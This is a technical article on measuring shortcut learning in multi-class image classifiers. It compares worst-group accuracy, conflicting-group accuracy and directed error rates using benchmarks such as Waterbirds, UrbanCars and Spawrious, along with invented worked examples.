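# Metrics for measuring shortcut learning in multi-class image classifiers

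## What a shortcut is and what changes with many classes

Image classification assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species, or "benign" and "malignant" for a mark on the skin. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, whose answers depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using pictures that people have already labelled. The usual training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the weights with the smallest average loss over the training set, where loss is a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. The average loss doesn't measure which part of a picture an answer is based on. If most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water, the network can often get "waterbird" right by recognising water, and it may learn the water instead of the bird.

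*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned this example into a data set called Waterbirds. It places birds from one collection of photographs onto landscapes from another, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the images in each class, so a network that ignored the birds could still label about 95 per cent of the training images correctly.

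The bird's body is a core feature, which is a visual feature that helps define the class. The water is a spurious feature, or cue, because it accompanies the class in training but does not help define it. A spurious feature's associated class is the class it accompanied in training, so the associated class of water is "waterbird". A shortcut is a spurious feature that the trained classifier uses to predict a class.

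Which features count as core depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's body the spurious one. Spurious correlations can exist in the world as well as arise from data collection. Waterbirds live near water, so even a representative sample of the world's birds would contain that correlation. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures, however, comes from how someone collected them.

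A spurious correlation can be strong. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious feature can correlate perfectly with the label in a given data set, which seems right. In a collection of skin images that Le and colleagues studied, coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign images and in none of the malignant ones, so within the collection a patch guarantees a benign label. The correlation is still spurious, because the patch is not part of what makes a mark on the skin benign.

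### Correlation, encoding and use

The statement that a network "has learned a spurious correlation" may mean only that the data set contains the correlation. Anyone with the labels and a list of the images' backgrounds can compute that before training begins. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this a shortcut opportunity. They reserve the word "shortcut" for a decision rule that works on test images drawn in the same way as the training images but fails on systematically different ones. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) similarly distinguishes a feature's predictivity, meaning how well it indicates the label, from how much a model relies on it. A network may rely on a background more than its predictivity would justify, or hardly at all.

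The statement may also mean that the network encodes the feature. A typical classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers z₁, …, z_d, its internal representation. Its last layer then computes a score for each class k, w_k1·z₁ + … + w_kd·z_d plus a constant, and predicts the class with the highest score. The network encodes water if we can recover "water or land" from the z's, for example by training a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on them. The network can encode the water without using it, because the weights w may give the water-related numbers almost no influence on the scores.

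Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, based a method on this gap. They keep the representation fixed and refit the last layer on a small set of images in which background and bird do not correlate. A probe could therefore recover the same information from the z's as before. Refitting changes how much each feature contributes to the prediction, as *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) also notes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, argue more generally that finding information inside a network and showing that the network uses it require different tests. To test for use, they transplant internal activity from one image's run into another's and check whether the prediction changes.

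A classifier uses the background as a shortcut if changing the background, with the bird held fixed, changes the prediction. Metrics for shortcut learning mainly concern this causal use, although some approach it indirectly, by comparing different images rather than altering one. Terms vary between papers. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature "correlated" while its link to a class exists only in the data, and "spurious" once the classifier has picked it up, which is close to what others call a shortcut. The paper uses the stricter term "harmful" for a feature that triggers the prediction of its class when no object of that class is in the picture.

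### One table of counts

Let K be the number of classes, y the true class of an image, ŷ the classifier's prediction, a the spurious feature in the image, and c(a) that feature's associated class. An image is aligned if c(a) = y, like a waterbird on water. It is conflicting if it has a spurious feature with c(a) ≠ y, like a waterbird on land. It is feature-free (a = 0) if it has none of the spurious features under study. A group consists of all images with the same y and a.

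The terms "aligned" and "conflicting" follow *Learning from Failure* (2020), which applied them to ten-class tasks such as recognising coloured digits. They are still used, for example in *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which reports "cue-aligned" accuracy, but their meaning varies slightly. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) counts an image as conflicting if the spurious feature would fail to predict its label. Read literally, this includes images without the feature, which are better kept separate because they provide the baseline for measuring the feature's effect.

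Images without the spurious feature also need to be made carefully. Kirichenko and colleagues discuss images whose top half shows a 0 or a 1 as the spurious feature, and observe that blanking out the top half may not be neutral. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a blank half may count as evidence for the class associated with 1.

Let N(y, a, ŷ) be the number of test images with true class y, spurious feature a and prediction ŷ. Suppose there are three classes, waterbirds, forest birds and desert birds, with water, forest and sand as their associated backgrounds, and that some images have a plain grey background instead. The counts below are invented and cover only waterbirds, with 100 images in each row.

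| Background a | Kind of image | ŷ = waterbird | ŷ = forest bird | ŷ = desert bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | aligned | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| forest | conflicting | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| sand | conflicting | 70 | 8 | 22 |
| grey | feature-free | 85 | 8 | 7 |

Each row is a group, and its accuracy is N(y, a, y) divided by the row total, which is 60 per cent for waterbirds in the forest. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest group accuracy in the full table. The conflict error rate is the share of conflicting images with any wrong prediction, here (40 + 30)/200 = 35 per cent. The directed error rate counts only the cells in which ŷ = c(a), here (35 + 22)/200 = 28.5 per cent. The grey row gives the rates at which the classifier labels waterbirds as forest birds (8 per cent) or desert birds (7 per cent) when the background is neither forest nor desert. Subtracting the average of these two rates, 7.5 per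 cent, from the directed error rate gives an excess directed error rate of 21 percentage points.

All of the counting metrics are sums and ratios over this table, so the table is more useful to publish than any single metric. But building it requires knowing a for every test image, and it leaves out both the classifier's confidence and any pairing between an original picture and its edited copy.

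### More than two classes

Some of the formal work covers only two classes. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Existing accounts emphasize failure on shifted data, the absence of a causal link to the label, or fragility under tiny adversarial changes. Their definition compares pairs of images. For pairs with the same kind of bird but different backgrounds, S_background is the rate at which the classifier gives both images the same label, minus the rate at which the true labels agree. S_bird is the same quantity for pairs with the same background but different birds. The background is a shortcut relative to the bird if S_background < S_bird, and the "shortcut bias" is (S_bird − S_background)/2. A classifier that looks only at the background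 has S_background = 0 − 1 = −1 and S_bird = 1 − 0 = 1, so its bias is 1. One that looks only at the bird gets 0 for both.

This score depends only on whether two predictions agree, not on which class the classifier predicts when it is misled. With two classes this loses no information, because there is only one wrong answer. Every misclassified waterbird on land is labeled a "landbird", so the conflict error rate equals the directed error rate. With three or more classes, errors can fall on different wrong classes. If a ten-class classifier fails on blurred pictures and its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only one error in nine falls on the class associated with the background. A much larger share suggests that the background is causing the errors.

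More classes also make a classifier less likely to be right by chance. Random guessing gets half the answers right on average with two classes and a quarter with four. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason for using four dog breeds in their *Spawrious* benchmark, which sets the breeds against six backgrounds.

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of classes. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each pair of label and attribute, so the number of groups is the number of classes times the number of attribute values. If each of K classes has one spurious feature of its own, there are K aligned groups and K(K − 1) conflicting ones. That gives 2 and 2 for two classes, 10 and 90 for ten, and 1,000 and 999,000 for a thousand. With a thousand classes, a test set of 50,000 images would leave at least 949,000 conflicting groups empty. Even small benchmarks leave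 some groups empty. In the easy one-to-one version of Spawrious, every test bulldog stands on dirt, which was the labrador's background in training, and every test dachshund stands in snow, which was the corgi's. Labradors and corgis also each appear on one background that belonged to another class, so the test set contains four of the twelve possible conflicting groups.

Having several spurious features multiplies the number of groups again. *Inference Dynamics* groups the images of the car data set UrbanCars by type of car, background and accompanying object. Each of these has two values, which makes eight groups. An image can then be aligned in its background but conflicting in its object, so anyone who calls an image "conflicting" has to specify the cue.

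So far each feature has had one associated class, but classes can share features. Ye and colleagues describe the basic case, in which the same attribute occurs with classes y and y′, and a model that uses it to predict y misclassifies images of y′. Neuhaus and colleagues expect the model to favour the class with more training images containing the feature, for example when jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains. Lynch and colleagues construct a balanced case, in which bulldogs and dachshunds appear equally often in desert and in jungle. The desert then has two associated classes, so a directed error on a desert image is a prediction of either one. They also include a background that all four breeds share in equal proportion. Images with this background can serve as feature-free images because it favours no class.

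A feature may be core for one class and spurious for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of flowers, which are core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". Features therefore have to be labeled as spurious for each class separately, rather than once for the whole task. Some groups also become impossible rather than rare, since a picture without a flower cannot be a picture of a daisy. The correct answer may also be ambiguous. If a picture labeled "monarch butterfly" shows the butterfly on a daisy, the prediction "daisy" counts as wrong even though the picture contains one.

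### Two harms

Geirhos and colleagues mention a cow on a beach that a network fails to recognise because the usual cue for its class is missing. They also mention a green hillside with no animals that a network might label as a herd of grazing sheep because the cue for that class is present. In a classification test, this second kind of error more usually affects an image of some other class. Neuhaus and colleagues name both variants of the second error. A "spurious class extension" occurs when a network predicts a class for pictures without its object, such as a bird feeder labelled "hummingbird". A "spurious shared feature" occurs when the network predicts the class for images of another class that has the same feature. A picture that belongs to none of the K classes has no true label y, so counting it takes an extra row in the table.

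In Waterbirds, the harm from a missing cue cannot be separated from the harm from a misleading one. A waterbird on land lacks the water cue and has the land cue, and both may contribute to its misclassification. In the skin images, a patch is either present or absent, so the two harms can be tested separately. A benign image without a patch tests the effect of the missing cue, and a malignant image with a patch tests whether the cue leads to a false benign prediction. The collection had no malignant images with patches, so Le and colleagues made some by adding patches.

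Feature-free images serve the same purpose in a task with many backgrounds. In the invented table, accuracy on waterbirds falls from 95 per cent on water to 85 per cent on grey, a 10-point drop attributed to the missing cue. It falls by a further 25 points, to 60 per cent, when forest replaces grey. Predictions of "forest bird" also rise by 27 points, while predictions of "desert bird" fall by 2, so the added errors all go to the class associated with forest. This interpretation assumes that the birds in the three rows are otherwise comparable and that grey is neutral.

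The two harms also appear in different parts of the table. Misclassifying forest birds that lack a forest background lowers the accuracy of the forest bird class. If a forest background instead leads the model to label waterbirds and desert birds as forest birds, the accuracy of those other classes falls, and with a thousand classes the loss may be spread thinly over as many as 999 of them.

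## Measuring by group accuracy

Most work on shortcut learning reports some form of group accuracy, which reduces the accuracies of the groups to one number. These metrics differ in how they compute that number and in which labels they require.

The table below extends the invented bird example to all three classes and leaves out the grey backgrounds. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on 100 test images, with the number of training images in that group in brackets. Many of the forest birds live beside rivers, so 450 of their 1,000 training images have a water background.

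| True class | Water | Forest | Sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird | 95 (900) | 60 (50) | 70 (50) |
| forest bird | 84 (450) | 96 (500) | 81 (50) |
| desert bird | 56 (50) | 57 (50) | 67 (900) |

### The formulas

Let A(g) = N(y, a, y) / Σₖ N(y, a, k) be the accuracy of a group g = (y, a), m the number of groups, and m_c the number of conflicting groups.

| Metric | Formula | Labels needed | Value (%) |
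|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy (WGA) | min over g of A(g) | class and spurious feature of every test image | 56 |
| Average group accuracy | (1/m) Σ A(g) over all groups | the same | 74 |
| Accuracy on conflicting images | (1/m_c) Σ A(g) over conflicting groups | the same, plus each feature's associated class | 68 |
| Minority-group accuracy | mean of A(g) over groups that are rare in training | the same as for WGA, plus the training count of each group | 64.8 |
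| Average–worst gap | average accuracy − WGA | the same as for WGA | 18 |
| Worst-class accuracy | min over y of Σₐ N(y, a, y) / Σₐ Σₖ N(y, a, k) | class only | 60 |

Published versions of these formulas need checking. Ye and colleagues define worst-group accuracy in words as the minimum accuracy across groups, but their equation averages 1(f(x) ≠ y), which equals one when the prediction is wrong. The equation therefore gives the lowest error rate, which belongs to the best group. On the bird table, this is 4 per cent, from forest birds in the forest. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses 1[f(x) = y], which gives 56 per cent and matches the verbal definition. The survey by Ye and colleagues has the same error in its formulas for average group accuracy and accuracy on conflicting images. Subtracting the result from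 one corrects those two formulas, but for worst-group accuracy it gives 96 per cent, which is the best group's accuracy.

When the conflicting groups are the same size, as they are here, accuracy on conflicting images is one minus the conflict error rate of 32 per cent, or 68 per cent. When group sizes differ, averaging the group accuracies weights every group equally, while pooling the images gives larger groups more weight, so researchers should state which method they used.

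Ye and colleagues note that the conflicting groups are typically the minority groups of the training set, and many papers use the two terms interchangeably, but a conflicting group is not always a minority group. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, describe CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men are rare in it, but non-blond men and women are about equally common. If the feature "woman" has "blond" as its associated class, non-blond women are a conflicting group but not a small one. The same is true of forest birds on water in the bird table, if a minority group is defined as one with fewer than 100 training images. Leaving them out lowers the figure from 68 to 64.8 per cent. LaBonte and colleagues instead call every group except the largest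 in its class a minority group within that class, a definition that would include forest birds on water.

The gap also has several versions, which are not comparable with one another. The 18 points in the table come from subtracting WGA from the average over groups. LaBonte and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy on Waterbirds, because the test set has different proportions. This approximates the accuracy on new images drawn like the training images. For the bird example, the weighted average is 82.6 per cent and the gap is 26.6 points. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) subtracts the worst group's accuracy from the best group's, which would give 40 points.

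Worst-class accuracy needs no labels for the spurious feature, but it hides differences within a class. Waterbirds score 75 per cent as a class but only 60 per cent in the forest. The metric also depends on the mix of backgrounds in the test set. Desert birds score 60 per cent when all three backgrounds are equally common and 66 per cent when the backgrounds match the training proportions.

For the other metrics, someone must first identify the spurious feature and label it in every test image. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert point out in *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) that some features, such as patterns in an image's frequency components, are invisible to people. A classifier can therefore have a high WGA over the labelled backgrounds and still depend on a feature that nobody labelled. Labels are often needed before testing too. In the comparison by Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues in *Stylized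 Meta-Album* (2025), even the methods that train without group labels use them on the validation set, the held-out images used to choose training settings.

### What many groups do to a minimum

Suppose that a classifier has a true accuracy of 80 per cent on every group and that each group has 50 test images. Each group's observed accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. Under a normal approximation, the lowest of four independent values is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below it. The expected WGA is therefore about 74 per cent with 4 groups, 66 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 400, although the classifier is equally good on every group.

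Mussard and colleagues give a formula for this effect. For K classes and K values of the spurious feature, with group accuracies of mean μ and standard deviation σ, they estimate the expected minimum as μ − σ√(2 log K²). This approximation is for large numbers of normally distributed values, and it overstates the drop at the sizes above, giving about 71 and 63 per cent instead of 74 and 66. The expected minimum does still fall as the number of groups grows, so a WGA from a benchmark with 4 groups is not comparable with one from a benchmark with 100.

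More test images shrink the effect. With 500 per group, the expected minimum over 100 groups is about 75.5 per cent. Readers can also check whether a reported minimum is lower than chance would produce. If all nine bird groups had a true accuracy of 74 per cent, the expected minimum with 100 images each would be about 67.5 per cent. The observed 56 per cent is far below that, so at least one group is probably worse than the average.

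The true minimum can also fall as the number of groups grows. Mussard and colleagues note that a larger set of groups is more likely to include an unusually difficult one, and that one such group is enough to lower WGA. The observed minimum doesn't show how much of a drop is real and how much is due to sampling.

Their data collection shows both effects. It uses style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the colours and textures of another picture. Each of its 12 data sets combines 20 classes with 20 styles, making 400 groups. For each experiment they select K classes and K styles and tie each class to one style. They then keep only 5 to 20 per cent of the training images in the other K(K − 1) groups, while the test set stays balanced.

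To make the minimum less noisy, they propose Top-M worst-group accuracy, the mean accuracy of the M lowest groups. For the birds, the Top-3 value is (56 + 57 + 60)/3, or 57.7 per cent. They use it only to choose training settings on the validation set, and still report ordinary WGA on the test set. For a method that cuts every group to the same size before training, with K = 8 and so 64 groups, choosing by Top-3 instead of WGA gave a higher final WGA on five of six data sets. WGA rose from 59.5 to 66.9 per cent on the plant images and from 84.2 to 94.2 per cent on the birds, but some of the other gains were within the error margins, and WGA fell slightly on the dogs. With K = 2 there are only four groups, so Top-3 is close to the plain average and the choice made little difference. The gains at K = 8 suggest that noise in the minimum had led to worse settings.

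Mussard and colleagues also find that the advantage of special training methods over ERM shrinks as K grows. At K = 12, none of the methods that don't use group labels significantly beat ERM on any of the eight data sets tested. They suggest that seeing more varied examples makes a network rely less on style. That may be so, but a minimum over 144 groups is also noisier and harsher than a minimum over four, which alone would make differences between methods harder to detect.

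### Small and empty groups

An empty group has an accuracy of 0/0, and assigning it a value by convention gives no information about the model. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) treats such estimates as undefined, and notes that the variance of the other estimates is typically inversely proportional to the number of samples. In a diabetes data set it examines, almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 samples. If a group's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points with 25 images and about 18 with 5 images. With one image per group, each measured accuracy is either 0 or 100 per cent, and WGA across 100 groups is almost certain to be zero.

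The simplest remedy is to take the minimum only over groups above some size. Lowering the size limit adds groups and cannot raise the minimum, so the limit and the excluded groups should be reported with the result. Another remedy is to merge groups, for example by pooling all conflicting images of a class, leaving K groups instead of K(K − 1). Merging can hide a badly affected group by averaging it with unaffected ones. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), on clinical predictions, objects to both excluding and merging groups for this reason and develops estimators for small groups instead. These estimators gave a useful estimate for a group with only 11 relevant cases, but the confidence intervals could still be too wide for the smallest groups.

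The choice of groups affects training as well as measurement. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* compares groupings used in training methods that rebalance the data or minimise the worst group's loss. Some groupings improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, while others lowered it and widened the gap between the best and worst groups.

### Separate gaps for two spurious features

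Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the car data set UrbanCars to study two spurious features at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, with an urban or country object, such as a fireplug or a cow, beside it. In training, the background and the object each match the car in 95 per cent of images, independently of each other. Within each class, both match in 90.25 per cent of images, only the background matches in 4.75 per cent, only the object matches in another 4.75 per cent, and neither matches in 0.25 per cent. The test set contains equal numbers of images from all eight combinations of car, background and object type.

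Li and colleagues argue that WGA is a poor summary here, because it reflects only the groups in which neither feature matches. It does not reveal which feature the classifier depends on. They therefore start from in-distribution accuracy, the average of the group accuracies weighted by training frequency, and define three drops from it:

- The background gap is the drop to images in which only the background fails to match.
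- The co-occurring-object gap is the drop to images in which only the object fails to match.
- The combined gap is the drop to images in which neither matches.

A network trained with ERM had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6 per cent. Accuracy dropped by 15.3 points to 82.3 per cent with the wrong background, by 11.2 points to 86.4 per cent with the wrong object, and by 69.2 points to 28.4 per cent with both wrong. The combined drop is far larger than the sum of the separate ones. A plausible explanation is that the car and one matching feature together usually outweigh one misleading feature, but the car alone does not outweigh two.

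The separate gaps matter most when someone tries to fix the classifier. Li and colleagues applied group DRO, a training method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss of the worst group, but gave it labels only for the background. Compared with ERM tuned on the same labels, the background gap shrank from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the object gap grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points. The network relied less on the background shortcut and more on the object shortcut. Accuracy on the hardest images, where neither feature matches, rose from 29.3 to 39.5 per cent, so that figure alone would have shown only an improvement.

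Gaps should be reported with the in-distribution accuracy they are measured from, because a classifier that is equally poor on every group has no gap. When Li and colleagues cut all eight groups to the size of the smallest, which keeps about 1 per cent of the training images, the three gaps were only 4.7, 0.3 and 6.3 points. But in-distribution accuracy was 71.1 per cent, so accuracy on images where neither feature matched was 64.8 per cent. Group DRO with labels for both features had larger gaps on all three measures but reached 75.2 per cent on those images.

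### Reversing the correlation at test time

UrbanCars balances its test set, so half of its test images still have a background that matches the car. Spawrious, the dog-breed benchmark by Lynch and colleagues, goes further and makes the correlation between a breed and its training background negative at test time. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97 per cent of its images in one training set and 87 per cent in another. The remaining images have the background that all the breeds share, and they form small minority groups that are not conflicting. At test time, each breed appears only on a background that differs from both. The "hard" variant forms a closed cycle:

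| Breed | Main training background | Test background | Associated class of the test background |
|---|---|---|---|
| bulldog | jungle | mountain | dachshund |
| dachshund | mountain | snow | labrador |
| labrador | snow | desert | corgi |
| corgi | desert | jungle | bulldog |

Every test image here is conflicting, so plain test accuracy is accuracy on conflicting images, and the conflict error rate is one minus that accuracy. Each breed has only one test background, so each group is a whole class and WGA equals worst-class accuracy. In the many-to-many version, where each background has two associated classes, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds at test time, so all of those test images are conflicting too.

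The "medium" one-to-one variant is an exception because its test set shows corgis in snow, a background that no breed had during training. A quarter of its test images therefore have an unfamiliar background instead of a misleading one, and the variant's accuracy reflects both kinds of difficulty.

Lynch and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common 50-layer network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With ERM it scored 77.5 per cent on the easy one-to-one variant, 76.6 on medium and 71.3 on hard. All the methods they tried scored 98 to 99 per cent on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images. The breeds are therefore not hard to tell apart, and the drop of about 27 points on the hard variant must come from the new combinations of breed and background. The drop includes both the loss of the familiar background and the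 effect of the misleading one. Also testing every breed on the shared background would help to separate these two effects.

The names of the variants are only a rough guide to their difficulty. Lynch and colleagues set the levels by how well an ERM classifier did and offer no theoretical reason for them. In the many-to-many version, the same ResNet50 scored 53.1 per cent on medium and 58.7 per cent on hard.

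### A hard class or a shortcut

A wrong answer lowers group accuracy by the same amount whether the background misled the classifier, the bird was half hidden, or the label was wrong. In the bird table, desert birds on water are the worst group, at 56 per cent. But desert birds score only 67 per cent on sand, so most of the errors seem to come from difficulty recognising desert birds. A forest background affects waterbirds much more, lowering their accuracy from 95 to 60 per cent, but WGA does not reflect this drop because 60 is higher than 56. Someone who used WGA to measure shortcut use would therefore look for the problem in the wrong class.

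A model that does not exploit spurious features can still have a low WGA, although Ye and colleagues write that its WGA will be high. For example, a classifier could ignore backgrounds completely but confuse desert birds with forest birds. It is safer to draw conclusions from high accuracy. If accuracy is high in every conflicting group, and the groups are large enough to give reliable estimates, the labelled feature cannot be causing many errors in them.

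The way a network is trained can also change WGA, even when each class appears with each background as often as before. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes of Waterbirds by discarding landbirds at random. This lowered WGA, which they attribute to the loss of images from the already small group of landbirds on water. On CelebA, where the small group belongs to the smaller class, the same procedure raised WGA. When they instead showed the network the smaller class more often, WGA on CelebA collapsed as training continued. They believe this was probably because the network overfitted the few blond men. WGA alone does not show whether these changes altered how much the networks relied on background or gender. They add that the worst group is usually, but not always, a minority group, and that Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels.

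Results from models that never trained on the benchmark are even harder to interpret. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions, on UrbanCars. Two models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 83.1 and 83.0 per cent, had WGAs of 86.4 and 31.2 per cent. Guessing between two classes would give about 50 per cent, so the second model makes a systematic error. Its low WGA could result either from reliance on the background and the object or from a bias towards one class's descriptions, which would lower accuracy on every group of the other class.

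Many methods that have no group labels make a related assumption, that the training images a network gets wrong are the ones that lack the shortcut. Le and colleagues object that this is not guaranteed, and that a network that fits its training set perfectly makes no errors to learn from.

Comparing groups within a class removes some of the ambiguity. Moving from the class's own background to the worst other one lowers accuracy by 35 points for waterbirds and 11 for desert birds, which ranks the two classes by the effect of the background rather than by their difficulty. The comparison still does not show which wrong class the classifier chose. Two classifiers can have the same WGA even when only one of them misclassifies images as the class associated with the background.

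There is still a good case for counting all errors. A person who relies on the classifier to find waterbirds in a forest gets a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, whatever the cause. Mussard and colleagues have this kind of harm in mind when they mention automated hiring and loan screening, where a system that fails one group treats its members unfairly whether it learned a shortcut or was trained on too few examples of them. Group accuracy also includes errors that a narrower metric would miss. If removing the water makes a network mislabel waterbirds as many different classes, all of those errors lower the group's accuracy, even though few of the wrong labels are the class associated with the new background.

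## Counting errors towards the class whose spurious feature is present

If most of the 4s in a set of coloured training digits are orange, a network may learn to classify orange digits as 4s. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) gives the example of an orange 0 that such a network labels as a 4. Group accuracy counts this as one error among the orange 0s, as it would if the network had predicted 6. Recording the predicted class separates errors towards the class associated with the colour from other errors.

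Let j be a class with its own spurious feature. Written as probabilities, the two error rates for conflicting images are:

- conflict error rate = P(ŷ ≠ y | y ≠ j, feature of class j present)
- directed error rate = P(ŷ = j | y ≠ j, feature of class j present)

The excess directed error rate is the directed error rate minus P(ŷ = j | y ≠ j, feature of class j absent), measured on otherwise comparable images. All three names are descriptive, and the literature has no settled name for any of these rates. Most papers that use one define it in passing.

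### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose a task has ten classes, and two classifiers label the same 1,000 conflicting images and each get 600 right. Of the 400 images it gets wrong, classifier A assigns 360 to the class associated with the spurious feature in the image, while classifier B assigns 45. The last two rows of the table use control images without the feature.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
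|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 600 |
| Assigned to the feature's class | 360 | 45 |
| Assigned to another wrong class | 40 | 355 |
| Conflict error rate | 40% | 40% |
| Directed error rate | 36% | 4.5% |
| Assigned to the same class without the feature | 1.0% | 4.4% |
| Excess directed error rate | 35.0 points | 0.1 points |

If the 400 errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 44 would go to the feature's class, which is 4.4 per cent of the images. B's rate is almost exactly this, and A's is about eight times as high. A is probably using the feature as a shortcut, while B is probably just bad at recognising the classes. Their accuracies alone don't show this difference.

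The even spread is a rough baseline, because wrong answers are rarely spread evenly. A network that often misclassifies cats will label more of them as dogs than as lorries, whatever the background. The control measures how often the classifier chooses class j without that class's spurious feature, so it is the better baseline wherever suitable images exist.

### Why two classes are a special case

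For any number of classes, the errors on conflicting images split into two parts. With every probability taken over the images of other classes that contain the feature of class j,

P(ŷ ≠ y) = P(ŷ = j) + P(ŷ is neither y nor j).

The equation holds because y ≠ j, which makes every prediction of j an error. With two classes, y and j are the only possible predictions, so the last term is zero. The directed error rate then equals the conflict error rate, which is one minus the accuracy on the conflicting group.

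In this case, the excess rate also reduces to the accuracy on the other class's feature-free images minus the accuracy on its conflicting images.

With three or more classes, accuracy gives only an upper limit on the directed error rate. The ResNet50 that scored 71.3 per cent on the hard one-to-one variant of Spawrious misclassified 28.7 per cent of the images, so its directed error rate could be anything from 0 to 28.7 per cent. If the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong breeds, the rate would be 9.6 per cent. Each breed has only one test background in this variant, so a confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class receives each predicted label, would be enough to calculate the actual rate.

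The popularity of two-class benchmarks may explain why so few papers report a directed rate. *Inference Dynamics* reports group accuracy on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which loses no information because both tasks have two classes. *Learning from Failure* loses more by reporting accuracy on conflicting images, because its two tasks, coloured digits and small photographs with added corruptions such as blur, have ten classes each. A blurred ship may be misclassified because blur accompanied another class in training, or because the blur hides the ship. Both errors lower the accuracy, but only the first should raise the directed rate.

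### Existing versions and their names

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measure "spurious test accuracy", which is accuracy on images of every class except j after adding class j's spurious feature to each image. It equals one minus the conflict error rate, so a high value is good. MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, measure "spurious accuracy" on images that show a class's spurious feature but not its object, as the share that a classifier assigns to that class. Despite the similar name, this is a directed error rate, so a high value is bad.

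The images that MaungMaung and colleagues use do not show class j, and they may not show any of the other classes. In that case, y ≠ j means only that class j is absent, and the conflict error rate is undefined because the images have no correct class.

The most explicit formula comes from work on text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines an "associated-label prediction rate" as P(ŷ = y_k | feature present, y ≠ y_k), where y_k is the label that the feature accompanied in training. This is the directed error rate in different notation.

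Other work records the direction of errors but not the spurious feature. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (2019) counts how often a classifier mistakes one class for another, for example a violin for a cello. It also covers tasks in which a picture can have several labels, where one kind of confusion is predicting both "mouse" and "keyboard" for a picture that contains a computer mouse but no keyboard. This looks very much like a directed error, with the mouse as the spurious feature of "keyboard".

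Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, go further and use an image's misclassification to infer which spurious feature it contains. They train a network on a random 10 per cent of the training set, select the half of each class's images that it labels most confidently, and train a second network on those. Most of the selected images should be aligned, so the second network relies heavily on whatever spurious features the data contain. If it labels an image of another class as class i, they treat the image as containing a spurious feature associated with class i. They then use the confusion matrix instead of hand-labelled groups, with aligned images on the diagonal and conflicting ones elsewhere.

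Zhao and Zhang intend this for training when nobody has labelled the features, and it is useful there. It can't measure shortcut use, because it assumes what a directed error rate is meant to test. A violin misclassified as a cello would be counted in the same cell whether the cause was the similar look of the two instruments or the concert hall in the background. Zhao and Zhang say that the inferred cues may be "entangled, uninterpretable patterns".

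### Choices that change the number

The directed error rate divides the number of directed errors by the number of conflicting images. Dividing by the number of errors instead gives the directed share of errors, which is 360/400 = 90 per cent for classifier A and 45/400 = 11.25 per cent for B. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, the share would be 11.1 per cent. The share does not measure how many errors a classifier makes. A third classifier with only 10 errors in 1,000 images, 9 of them directed, has the same 90 per cent share as A but a directed error rate of 0.9 per cent. The share is also unstable when there are few errors, and undefined when there are none. Shape bias, a metric for images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, also leaves some images out of its denominator.

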